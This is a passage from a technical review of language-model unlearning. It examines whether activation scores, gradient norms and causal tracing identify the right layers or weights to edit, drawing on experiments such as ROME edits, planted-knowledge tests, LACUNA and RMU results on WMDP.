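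For each fact, they ran ROME separately at nine layers between the first and the last. They measured success by how far the edit raised the probability $p$ of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on the facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores by itself, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

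These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving tracing little variation to explain. Much of the 94.7% presumably comes from the last layer doing worse than the others. But the finding doesn't depend on ROME alone. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three other editing methods and several other tasks, including one that lowers the probability of the true answer, which is close to unlearning. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the edit used the same noisy input as tracing, a task with little practical use.

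The experiments used short factual prompts and two fairly small models. They tested two ways of locating facts, tracing and a variant that sets activations to zero, but did not test activation scores or gradient norms. They evaluated edits only by the model's outputs afterwards.

### Why an edit in another layer can work

Layers work in series, so a change at one of them can cancel a change at another. A simplified model with three layers, each of which only multiplies its input by a matrix, shows this exactly. Before the model learns some fact, its output for input $x$ is $W_3 W_2 W_1 x$. Suppose that learning the fact adds $\Delta$ to the middle matrix and changes nothing else, so the output becomes $W_3 (W_2 + \Delta) W_1 x$. The obvious way to unlearn the fact is to subtract $\Delta$ again. But someone could leave the middle layer alone and replace the last matrix with

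$$W_3' = W_3 W_2 (W_2 + \Delta)^{-1}$$

The product $W_3'(W_2+\Delta)W_1$ then equals $W_3W_2W_1$, so the model gives its old output for every input. Replacing the first matrix with $W_1' = (W_2+\Delta)^{-1}W_2W_1$ works equally well. As long as $W_2+\Delta$ is invertible, editing any one of the three layers can restore the old output exactly, although only one of them stores the fact.

A residual stream fits this picture if each layer's matrix is the identity plus whatever the layer adds. Real layers are not linear, so an edit elsewhere can cancel the stored fact only approximately, and perhaps only on texts like those used in training. Hase and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis, that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it,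 which suggests that where information enters the stream should matter.

A test of outputs can also miss knowledge that remains in the weights. In the three-matrix model, the change $\Delta$ is still in the middle layer after the edit to $W_3$, so any later training that moves $W_3$ back towards its old value will bring the fact back.

### Localisation scores against random choices

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, presented at the EMNLP conference, brought the question to unlearning and tested scores based on activations and on gradients. They scored parts of MLPs smaller than a layer. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the rows of its down-projection,

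$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

where the coefficients $m_i(x)$ depend on the input. On a common view, each value vector $v_i$ carries a piece of factual information and $m_i(x)$ determines how much of it the MLP adds to the stream.

Three methods ranked the value vectors by their relevance to the forget set:

- Activations multiplies the size of the coefficient by the length of the value vector, averages over the tokens of the answer, and normalises within each layer.
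- MemFlex, from *To Forget or Not?* (2024), selects places where the forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain gradient.
- WAGLE multiplies weights by their forget gradients and subtracts a penalty for interfering with the retain set.

Lee and colleagues trained the top 10% of value vectors with NPO and compared the results with training a random 10%. The forget set was a tenth of TOFU.

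Each unlearning method can trade forgetting against retention, so a single pair of scores may only reflect where someone stopped. To compare methods, Lee and colleagues ran each one until forgetting was almost complete, then blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5%. This gave a curve of forgetting against retention, and the area under it is the first measure in the table. They measured forgetting by how much of an answer the model must see before it can finish the rest. The second measure is TOFU's forget quality when the model has lost 5% of its general usefulness, on a logarithmic scale where values closer to zero are better.

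| Value vectors trained | Area, Llama-3.1-8B | Area, OLMo2-7B | Forget quality, Llama-3.1-8B | Forget quality, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 | −14.87 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 | −16.84 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 | −15.97 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 | −16.61 | −15.17 |

Random selection has the best figure in every column, though some of the gaps are small. On Llama, the areas for Activations and WAGLE are within about one and a half standard deviations of the random result, which is an average of three selections. But none of the scores beats random selection, so these results give no reason to compute one.

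The learning rates suggest why. Lee and colleagues adjusted the rate for each method until forgetting was nearly complete. Randomly chosen vectors needed a rate of 0.00006, while those chosen by Activations and WAGLE needed only 0.00001. So the scores probably do identify vectors where a small change has a large effect on the forget set. But changing those vectors seems to harm retained knowledge just as much. The same thing happened when SLUG's designers chose a CLIP layer by its forget gradient alone.

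The comparison may be unfair to MemFlex and WAGLE because they were not designed to rank value vectors. MemFlex normally selects whole modules, and WAGLE selects individual weights. Lee and colleagues also tested WAGLE as its designers had used it, by training its top 80% of individual weights. It scored lower than a random 80% on both area (0.532 against 0.536) and forget quality (−13.54 against −11.40). When they trained only 5% of the value vectors, or replaced NPO with RMU, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than the random choice but again a worse forget quality.

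### Planting the knowledge in known vectors

A defender of localisation could reply that these scores simply failed to find the right vectors. Lee and colleagues removed that possibility by deciding in advance where the knowledge would go:

1. Train the whole model on the retain set only. The result has never seen the forget set, so it is the ideal outcome of unlearning.
2. Pick a random 10% of all value vectors as the target region, and train the model on the forget set while allowing only those vectors to change.
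3. Pick another random 10% from outside the target region.
4. Unlearn the forget set twice from the model in step 2, once by changing only the target region and once by changing only the other region.

If location matters, the first run in step 4 should have a clear advantage, because it uses the exact location of the stored knowledge. The experiment used four losses, including WGA, which is gradient ascent with more weight on tokens the model is confident about, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know". Each figure is an average over five random choices of regions.

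| Model | Loss | Area, true region | Area, other region | Forget quality, true region | Forget quality, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | −10.00 | −10.33 |
| | NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | −8.56 | −9.45 |
| | DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | −13.60 | −13.26 |
| | RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | −13.64 | −13.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | WGA | 0.605 | 0.609 | −13.77 | −13.88 |
| | NPO | 0.639 | 0.638 | −14.33 | −14.19 |
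| | DPO | 0.568 | 0.561 | −13.52 | −13.62 |
| | RMU | 0.439 | 0.437 | −13.62 | −12.95 |

The true region does better in nine of the sixteen comparisons, about what we would expect by chance. None of the differences is statistically significant, and the smallest p-value is 0.31. With five repetitions, this doesn't prove that the two choices are equal, but their average areas never differ by more than 0.007, less than the variation between repetitions. A smaller check on invented personal records, such as phone numbers and email addresses, gave areas of 0.482 and 0.473, a difference also well within the noise.

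The choice of losses may explain this result, since most of them act on the model's output and don't constrain how training reaches it. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a loss that pulls every MLP's output towards that of the ideal model from step 1. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that unlearning has to change the weights that store the knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence about which layers to edit. Both regions are random samples from the whole model, so each contains about a tenth of the value vectors in every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is more than 1,400 vectors per layer. The vectors in the wrong region read the same input as their neighbours in the right region and write to the same stream, so they could easily cancel what those neighbours add. An experiment that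 planted the knowledge in layers 10 to 12 and then edited layers 20 to 22 would be a harder test, and these results don't show how it would turn out. The measures also depend on the model's outputs straight after unlearning, so they don't show whether the knowledge would return with more training.

### Masks on an image classifier

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (July 2026) report a similar tie on images in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They analyzed the components of SalUn, a method that trains only the weights with the largest forget gradients. Its loss combines training on random wrong labels for images of the class to be forgotten with ordinary training on the rest.

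They ran this loss on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, in three ways: with SalUn's mask, with a random mask of the same size, and with no mask. The masks covered half of the weights. All three versions stopped predicting the forgotten class altogether. To see what was left inside, Habbati and colleagues averaged the network's internal features for five images of the class and checked whether other images of that class were closest to this average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the results were as follows:

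| Model | Images of the forgotten class recovered |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.3% |
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% |
| Random mask | 93.9% |
| No mask | 93.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% |

Unlike most comparisons of this kind, the paper tests for equivalence directly. All three versions passed, using a margin of 5 percentage points fixed in advance. A mask based on squared gradients scored 93.4% and also passed. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer classes, the recovery test was too noisy to show whether the versions were equivalent. With a linear probe on the same features, the three versions differed by at most 0.6 points.

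Habbati and colleagues attribute the tie to the gradients being concentrated in the late layers. Before any unlearning on CIFAR-10, the last two of the network's four main stages and the output layer held about 92% of the forget gradient's squared norm and about 95% of the retain gradient's. Any mask that leaves some of those weights free will therefore act mostly there. Ranking layers by the forget gradient alone would favor the late layers for any class, and dividing by the retain gradient would leave little difference between layers to rank by.

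Their other explanation, that the masks for different classes are highly overlapping, is less convincing. The reported overlap on CIFAR-10 means that two such masks share about 57% of their weights, only slightly more than the 50% that two random masks would share. If anything, this strengthens the main result, since SalUn's selection varies a good deal from class to class and still does no better than a random one.

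Habbati and colleagues did compare depths in one further experiment, where they froze the last stage and the output layer and trained only the earlier layers, which hold about a quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4%. On CIFAR-100, though, the recovery test found 59.0% of the forgotten images, compared with 25.5% for SalUn and for retraining. A linear probe separated the class about equally well either way (92.2% and 92.5%). The choice of layers therefore made a large difference to one measure of what remained inside the network, but not to the other measure or to the output.

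In language models too, a method that selects weights should have to beat a random selection of the same size, trained with the same loss. The concentration of gradients in late layers may not carry over, since a classifier makes one decision at its output, while a language model retrieves many facts at different depths. Habbati and colleagues tested no transformers and make no claim about them. Even in the image experiments, the choice of weights might have mattered if the loss had removed more from the features. On CIFAR-10, all three versions left recovery within about a point of the original model, so the random-label loss removed almost nothing from the features whichever weights it changed.

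### Knowledge in known weights, and what survives further training

The best reply to the sceptics, also from July 2026, is *LACUNA*. In it, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue that unlearning can look successful while the knowledge stays in the weights, and that the only way to check is to know where the knowledge is. Using an attribution method to locate it would be circular, because the test would show only whether two methods agree. They therefore put the knowledge in a chosen place themselves, as Lee and colleagues did.

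They used two open language models from the OLMo family, with one and seven billion weights, and 1,200 profiles of invented people. They divided the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out the last two layers and a few special components. They then continued training the models on a mixture of ordinary text and personal data. Ordinary text could change any weight, but a text about someone in group 3 could change only group 3's weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the two sets had separate weights. This is closer to how a model normally learns than Lee and colleagues' procedure, because the personal data arrives alongside ordinary text.

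After unlearning, they scored every weight by how it had changed and computed an AUC, which is the chance that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. An AUC of 0.5 means the method did not target the right weights at all. They tried several ways of scoring the changes and, for each method, kept the most favourable one.

The comparison included MemFlex; SimNPO, which can change all the weights; and AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that edits the MLPs of layers 4 to 8. Boglioni and colleagues added an oracle that changes only the true weights. Its loss is plain gradient difference, so any success should owe little to the objective. The table gives the results for email addresses, with the two middle columns showing the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicts correctly.

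| Model | Method | AUC | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 |
| | MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| | SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
| | Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 |
| | MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |
| | SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 |
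| | Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |

SimNPO makes the model forget most of the addresses while barely favouring the weights that store them. This agrees with Lee and colleagues, who found that a model can stop giving an answer even if the weights that store it don't change. The disagreement is over whether such forgetting is good enough. In the larger model, SimNPO also lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points for all four kinds of personal data tested, while the oracle never lowered them by more than 1.5.

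Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the unlearned data. They trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people, and prompted it 200 times about each of the 100 people in the forget set. The oracle's models leaked email addresses least often. Models unlearned with SimNPO leaked more, and those unlearned with MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a large part of the forget set. The three-matrix model would predict this result, because canceling stored knowledge by editing other weights leaves the knowledge in place, and further training can undo the cancellation. Changing the weights that store it leaves less to recover.

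If this holds up, Hase and Lee's experiments found no benefit from knowing where the knowledge is stored because they measured only the model's immediate answers. For hazardous knowledge, it matters most whether the unlearning survives further training, since anyone who downloads an open model can train it further.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the location, though, because the oracle also differs from the other methods in its loss and in the number of weights it may change. It can edit only the three forget groups, which make up 15% of the eligible weights. There is no comparison like Lee and colleagues', with the same loss applied to a random 15% from elsewhere, so the oracle's advantage could come partly from editing fewer weights. The table also suggests that protecting general knowledge doesn't require precise localization. In the 7B model, MemFlex has an AUC of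 0.500 but matches the oracle on the forget set and on MMLU. It also gets every retained token right, although the probability it assigns to retained answers falls almost to zero, compared with 99.9% for the oracle.

The leakage result is also hard to interpret because the methods started from different levels. Before the attack, the 1B model still produced 63% of the tokens it was meant to forget after AlphaEdit, 37% after MemFlex, 18% after SimNPO and under 2% after the oracle. Leakage after the attack followed the same order. A model that has forgotten less will naturally leak more, wherever the method made its changes. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO and the oracle resisted the attack equally well, despite the same large difference in AUC. For phone numbers in the 7B model, MemFlex leaked nothing. So precision doesn't seem necessary to resist this attack, which Boglioni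 and colleagues call straightforward.

The oracle's AUC is high by construction, because the oracle can change only the weights in the forget groups. The useful comparison is between the other methods' AUCs and 0.5.

The main limitation for choosing layers is that the masks consist of random individual weights, so every layer they cover holds roughly the same share of each group. None of these layers is a meaningfully better target than another, and selecting whole modules, as MemFlex does, therefore adds no precision. Boglioni and colleagues also found that MemFlex did not favour the right weights inside the modules it chose. That is a fair criticism of MemFlex as a way to target individual weights, but it does not show whether gradient norms can identify the right layer.

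A version with layers looks feasible. In preliminary tests, masks made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons let the models memorise the data about as well as masks of random weights did. Masks covering 1% or 2% of the weights were too small, but 5% was enough. Two layers of the 32-layer model would be roughly 6% of the weights, so it may be possible to plant the profiles in two known layers and test which scores correctly identify those layers.

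### Which kind of location

In an earlier paper, *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) claimed that choosing the right layers makes forgetting more robust. They accept Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing does not show where to edit, but attribute this to the kind of localisation it performs. Causal tracing identifies the parts of the model that affect its output. These may be the parts that turn an answer into words, rather than the earlier parts that add the knowledge to the residual stream. If an edit changes only how the model reports a fact, a differently worded question can still retrieve it.

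They instead searched for the MLPs that look up facts. They trained linear probes to predict athletes' sports from the activations at each layer, and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. This resembles a separability score, but it measures the increase from one layer to the next, so information inherited from earlier layers doesn't raise a layer's score.

Guo and colleagues edited the sports of 16 or 64 athletes in three models with seven to nine billion weights, giving the main localisation methods the same number of trainable weights. They then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers when tracing had chosen the weights, but about 20% when the edits were in the lookup layers. The lookup edits also held up much better when the researchers turned the prompts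 into multiple-choice questions. The paper's baselines include random MLPs, a control that LACUNA lacks.

However, the relearning result comes from a single task. On the paper's other sports task, every method's edits were easy to reverse, and on a more varied set of facts, no method's edits were. The probe method also requires facts whose answers fall into a few categories, as they do for sports. For other facts, Guo and colleagues had to trace paths between components and select the lookup layers by hand. Documents about virology have neither a short list of answers nor an obvious path to trace.

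Both sides could accept that where knowledge is stored may affect what survives further training, even if it matters little for the model's immediate answers, and that a score can be useless for finding that location even if the location matters. On current evidence, neither activation size nor the gradient-based scores reliably beat a random choice of value vectors. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on whole layers, with knowledge planted in some of them. That test would have to compare the layers that hold the knowledge, the layers each score selects, and random layers at similar depths, while keeping the loss and the number of edited layers fixed. It would also have to bring every model to the same level of forgetting before retraining it, so that differences in leakage could not simply reflect how much each model had forgotten.

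## What the two scores measure and why they can disagree

Activation scores and gradient norms can favour different layers even on the same model and texts, because the gradient of a weight matrix is a product of two vectors, and the matrix's input activation is only one of them.

### The input and the error

Take one weight matrix $W$ inside a layer, and one token. The matrix receives an input $h$ and produces $y = Wh$. The backward pass then computes $\delta = \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial y$, the back-propagated error, whose entries are the rates at which the loss changes as each entry of $y$ changes. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $h_j$ and adds the result to $y_i$, so by the chain rule

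$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i h_j, \qquad \nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \delta h^{\top}, \qquad \big\|\delta h^{\top}\big\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \delta_i^2 h_j^2} = \|\delta\|_2\,\|h\|_2$$

For one token, the gradient norm of a weight matrix is the size of the matrix's input multiplied by how strongly the loss depends on the matrix's output. An activation score measures only the size of the input.

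Activation scores usually measure the residual stream or a layer's output, whereas the $h$ in this formula is the input to a single matrix. Current models rescale the stream to a roughly fixed length before passing it to the attention and MLP blocks, so the stream's growth with depth barely affects $\|h\|$ for the matrices that take the rescaled stream as input. The down-projection's input usually isn't rescaled this way, and its length can vary freely between layers and texts.

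A layer of a Llama-type model has seven large matrices, and the squares of their gradient norms add up to the square of the layer's gradient norm (apart from a few small rescaling weights). *Forgetting Only What Matters* scores layers by this whole-layer norm, but FOM-UL then trains only some of the matrices in the chosen layers, so the score includes gradients of weights that stay frozen. Adding up the squared norms of only the trainable matrices would suit the choice of layers better.

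For a text of many tokens, the gradient is the sum of the single-token gradients, and its squared norm is

$$\Big\|\sum_t \delta_t h_t^{\top}\Big\|^2 = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} (\delta_s \cdot \delta_t)(h_s \cdot h_t)$$

The terms with $s = t$ are the squared gradient norms of single tokens. The other terms are negative when two tokens have similar inputs but opposing errors. For example, suppose the forget set contains two texts that both begin with "the virus infects", one followed by "humans" and the other by "birds", and the model gives each word a probability of 50%. The first text's gradient raises the score of "humans" and lowers that of "birds", and the second does exactly the reverse. The two gradients at this position cancel in every layer, although the model has learned both continuations as well as the data allow. This cancellation doesn't affect an activation score that averages lengths,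 because lengths are never negative.

*GRAIL* (2025), an unlearning method that selects single weights, averages the absolute value of each weight's gradient over examples. This stops gradients from cancelling across examples, but they can still cancel across tokens within an example.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They describe one matrix in each of three layers, as if each set contained a single token. Bold marks the highest value for each of the four scores.

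| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input length $\lVert h\rVert$, forget set | 10 | 20 | **40** |
| Input length $\lVert h\rVert$, retain set | 5 | 18 | 40 |
| Error length $\lVert\delta\rVert$, forget set | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Error length $\lVert\delta\rVert$, retain set | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Activation ratio | **2.0** | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm, forget set | 6 | **8** | 4 |
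| Gradient norm, retain set | 3 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Gradient ratio | 2.0 | **4.4** | 1.0 |

Raw activation size picks the late layer, where every text produces a long vector. The activation ratio picks the early layer, where forget texts produce vectors twice as long as retain texts. Both gradient scores pick the middle layer. That layer's inputs have almost the same length for both sets, but the forget loss is four times as sensitive to the layer's output as the retain loss.

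With one token in each set, the two ratios are related by

$$\mathrm{Sig}(l) = R(l) \times \frac{\|\delta_f\|_2}{\|\delta_r\|_2}$$

if both scores use the same $h$ and we ignore the small constants. The rankings would be identical if the last factor were the same at every layer. Here it is 1, 4 and 1.

For a method that trains on an output loss, such as GradDiff, the middle layer looks best. To first order, an edit of length 0.1 there can raise the forget loss by 0.8 and the retain loss by at most 0.18, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 in the early layer. RMU needs the activations at its read layer to differ between the two sets, and their lengths differ most clearly in the early layer. The weights that hold the knowledge could be in any of the three layers.

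### Scores that combine activations and gradients

The weight-times-gradient score of Datta and colleagues has a simple meaning when someone adds it up over a whole matrix:

$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_{i,j} \delta_i W_{ij} h_j = \delta \cdot y$$

If the matrix's output shrank to zero, the loss would change by about $-\delta \cdot y$, which is the sum of Datta and colleagues' score, including its minus sign. The sum is therefore a first-order estimate of the effect of removing that output. Unlike the gradient norm, it also depends on direction. If a long output is at right angles to a large error, the sum is zero, because scaling the output up or down would not change the loss to first order. However, Datta and colleagues choose layers by counting extreme weights, and that count does not estimate the effect of removal.

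A first-order estimate can be inaccurate for a change as large as removal. For single MLP neurons, *SIMU* (2025) addresses this by raising a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and summing the gradients taken at each step. The sum, multiplied by the step size, approximates the full effect of switching the neuron on, even if the loss has flattened out by the time the activation reaches its normal value. Each step requires a backward pass.

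### How depth affects the two factors

Activations in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, while the backpropagated error tends to shrink. As with steering, a change of fixed size in an early layer is a larger share of the stream and passes through more layers.

Dang and colleagues measured something similar by adding a fixed noise vector to the average activation on forget texts and recording how far layer outputs moved relative to their usual size. In Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, deeper layers were less sensitive to the noise. This is indirect evidence about $\delta$, because they measured changes in activations rather than in the loss, and a random vector may not point in the directions that affect an answer.

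Gradients measured during unlearning also favoured early layers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, define the G-effect of an unlearning loss $\mathcal{L}_u$ as

$$e = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{R} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a measure of how badly the model performs, by default the ordinary prediction loss. With gradient ascent, the two gradients on the forget set are exact opposites, so a layer's G-effect on that set is minus its squared gradient norm. Wang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-2-7B and found much larger effects in the first third of the layers than in the middle or last third. They explain this by general knowledge being stored in early layers, but the longer routes from those layers to the output could produce the same pattern.

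FOM-UL's ratio mostly chose middle and late layers on TOFU, which is nearly the opposite of Wang and colleagues' result. If early layers also have large gradients on retain texts, the large values would cancel in the ratio, which would explain the difference. But the models also differ, and FOM-UL computes its ratio before training starts, while Wang and colleagues' largest values came from partway through training, when gradient ascent was already badly damaging the model.

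### The loss changes the ranking

Every $\delta$ is a derivative of a loss, so a gradient ranking depends on the loss as well as the model and the set of texts. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes NPO as gradient ascent with adaptive weights on the gradients. These weights all start at 1, so NPO initially gives the same ranking as plain gradient ascent.

Gradient ascent and NPO can rank layers differently once the model has forgotten some texts faster than others. Suppose text A has a gradient norm of 5 at layer 6 and 1 at layer 20, while text B has norms of 2 and 4 at the same layers. The average norms are 3.5 and 2.5, so layer 6 ranks first. Once text A's probability falls to a tenth of its original value, NPO with $\beta = 1$ multiplies its gradient by 0.18. If nothing else has changed, the averages under NPO are now about 1.5 and 2.1, so layer 20 ranks first, while gradient ascent still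 ranks layer 6 first. SimNPO has no reference model to make the starting weights equal, so its ranking can differ from gradient ascent's even at the first step.

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which Wang and colleagues proposed, changes the ranking in another way, by multiplying each token's gradient by $p^{\alpha}$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Under gradient ascent, a token's influence is proportional to $1-p$, so a token the model never learned, with $p = 0.01$, has about twice the influence of a token with $p = 0.5$. Under WGA with $\alpha = 1$, it has about a twenty-fifth of the influence. This weighting seems preferable to the plain loss for ranking layers on ordinary documents, which contain many words no model could predict.

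With RMU, the ranking also depends on the method's settings. Layers above the read layer score zero, so moving the read layer from 7 to 20 gives layers 8 to 20 non-zero scores, even though the model hasn't changed. The ranking can help someone choose which layers to edit below a given read layer, but not which read layer to use.

RMU's forget gradient also contains little information about the topic. At the read layer, the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation at token $t$ is

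$$\frac{2}{L_f}\big(h^{(\ell)}(t) - c\,u\big)$$

If $c$ is much larger than the activation's norm, this is close to $-2cu/L_f$ for every token. A recipe would then give nearly the same error at the read layer as a virology paper of the same length.

The forget-to-retain ratio is undefined for RMU before training. RMU's retain term penalises drift from the frozen original model, so at that point the term and its gradient are both zero, which makes the ratio's denominator zero at every layer. Adding the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents the division by zero, but the layers are then ranked by the forget gradient alone.

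Other penalties that compare the model with its original have the same problem, including the Kullback–Leibler penalty on retain texts and the retain term in TULIP, Kim and colleagues' method. FOM-UL avoids it by using ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. Its mismatch loss, however, starts with zero gradient because it also compares the model with its original. The FOM-UL paper nevertheless reports that training with the mismatch loss alone reduced residual memorisation from 5.80 to 1.56. Exact gradient steps would not have changed the model, so something else must have started the change, perhaps rounding errors that the optimiser magnified.

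We can compare layers by how much they could disturb RMU's retain term. For each retain token, we draw a vector $v$ with independent random entries of mean 0 and variance 1, take the gradient of $v \cdot h^{(\ell)}$ with respect to a layer's weights, and average its squared norm over the tokens. This measures how strongly those weights influence the activations that the retain term protects, and it isn't zero at the start of unlearning.

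The gradient of TULIP's forget loss reaches only the layers up to each input's own boundary. Layer 5 may receive a gradient from nearly every input, while layer 28 receives one only when the answer forms late. Averaging over all inputs therefore favors early layers when comparing layers.

### Cost in passes and memory

The table below gives approximate resource requirements for a model with $N = 7$ billion weights in 16-bit precision, processing one text of 512 tokens at a time. The weights alone take 14 GB.

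| Test | Passes per text | Operations per token | Memory beyond the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation score | 1 forward | $2N$ | Under 1 GB |
| Gradient norm, averaged over texts | 1 forward, 1 backward | $6N$ | A few GB |
| Norm of the average gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | $6N$ | 14 GB plus a few GB |
| Removing each of 32 layers in turn | 32 forward | $64N$ | Under 1 GB |

Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them saves most of the few gigabytes but adds another forward pass, which brings the total to $8N$ operations per token.

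Averaging the norms needs much less memory than taking the norm of the average. A program can compute the gradient of one matrix, add its squared length to a running total and discard the gradient, which takes up 90 MB for the largest matrix in a layer of Llama-2-7B (45 million entries). To get the norm of the average gradient, the program has to keep a running sum for every weight until it has processed all the texts. With the double sum over tokens, the program can also process several texts together and get a separate norm for each without building a gradient matrix for every text.

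Both scores are quick to compute. With 100 texts in each set, the activation score takes about 14 seconds on a graphics card that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second, and the gradient norm takes about 43 seconds. Dang and colleagues trained RMU for 500 steps with batches of four. If each step uses four texts from each set, scoring 100 texts per set covers as much text as 25 training steps. For a method like RMU, the extra time needed to compute gradients is therefore a weak reason to prefer activations.

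Published running times are little help in estimating how much computation scoring takes. *Forgetting Only What Matters* reports 20 minutes and 8 GB of memory for FOM-UL on Llama-2, but these figures cover the whole unlearning run. Seven billion weights in 16-bit precision would not fit into 8 GB, so the memory figure must be for compressed weights or exclude some of the memory used.

### Representation, storage and ease of editing

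A layer can have large activations without representing the topic. *Dissecting Language Models* points out that a neuron whose activation often changes can transmit more information than one whose activation is constant. However, the paper's root-mean-square score can still be higher for the constant neuron. For example, a neuron stuck at 10 scores 10, while one that switches between 5 and −5 depending on the topic scores 5. Subtracting each neuron's average activation before computing the score would correct this.

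Neither score distinguishes a layer that stores knowledge from one that passes it on. In Kim and colleagues' transplant experiment, upper layers that had never been trained on the forget set still produced the right answer from a transplanted activation. Both scores can be high in such layers, even though the layers store none of the knowledge.

The table shows what can be concluded from each result. "Forget" and "retain" refer to the two sets of texts, and the statements about editing apply to small changes to the original model.

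| Result | Representation | Storage | Ease of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High activation size | Weak evidence, since every text may produce long vectors there | No evidence, since the layer may have inherited the content | RMU needs a longer target vector at this layer |
| Low activation size | The vector's direction may still represent the topic | Does not rule out storage | RMU can use a shorter target, but the size does not show whether forgetting will be selective |
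| High activation ratio | The sets differ here, perhaps in topic or perhaps only in style | No evidence, since an earlier layer may have caused the difference | A loss on activations can treat the sets differently, but an output loss may affect both equally |
| Activation ratio near 1 | The sets may still differ in direction | Does not rule out storage | Does not rule out a selective edit |
| High gradient norm | Does not show that the activations represent the topic | Weak evidence, since the layer may only pass on or transform the content | A small edit can change the forget loss a lot, and perhaps the retain loss too |
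| Low gradient norm | The activations may still represent the topic clearly | Does not rule out storage, because gradients can cancel or be small for well-learned answers | Small edits with a shared direction have little effect on the average forget loss, but larger edits may have more |
| High gradient ratio | No direct evidence | Weak evidence, for the same reason as a high gradient norm | The layer offers much forgetting for the worst-case damage to retained knowledge |
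| Low gradient ratio | No direct evidence | Does not rule out storage | The worst case is poor, but a safe edit may exist if the forget and retain gradients point in different directions |

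## What WMDP and MMLU results show about layer choice

Most WMDP comparisons start from RMU's usual setting on Zephyr-7B, which uses layer 7 as the read layer and edits the MLPs of layers 5 to 7. Li and colleagues varied the read layer and the number of training steps to find this setting. They also applied RMU to two larger chat models. The scores are percentages of correct answers before and after unlearning.

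| | Zephyr-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 32 | 60 |
| Read layer | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Target length $c$ | 6.5 | 300 | 300 |
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 75.3 → 30.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 49.7 → 29.0 |
| MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 |

In all three models, the read layer is about a quarter of the way up. Training alternated between biology and cybersecurity texts, so the same three edited layers in each model worked for both topics. Zephyr's score on the chemistry questions, which training did not target, stayed at 45.8%, so an edit this early can still change one hazardous topic without affecting another.

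Other methods tested on WMDP also use early layers. KUDA edits layers 6 to 9, CRISP edits layers 3 to 9, and layer 3 did best in the steering sweep on Gemma-2-2B. But all these methods work on activations partway through the model. FOM-UL, which computes its losses at the output, mostly selected middle and late layers on TOFU. The preference for early layers may therefore come from the type of loss rather than where models store hazardous knowledge.

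The target length needs tuning too. Zephyr and Mixtral have the same number of layers and the same read layer, but their target lengths differ by a factor of 46.

### How large a difference has to be

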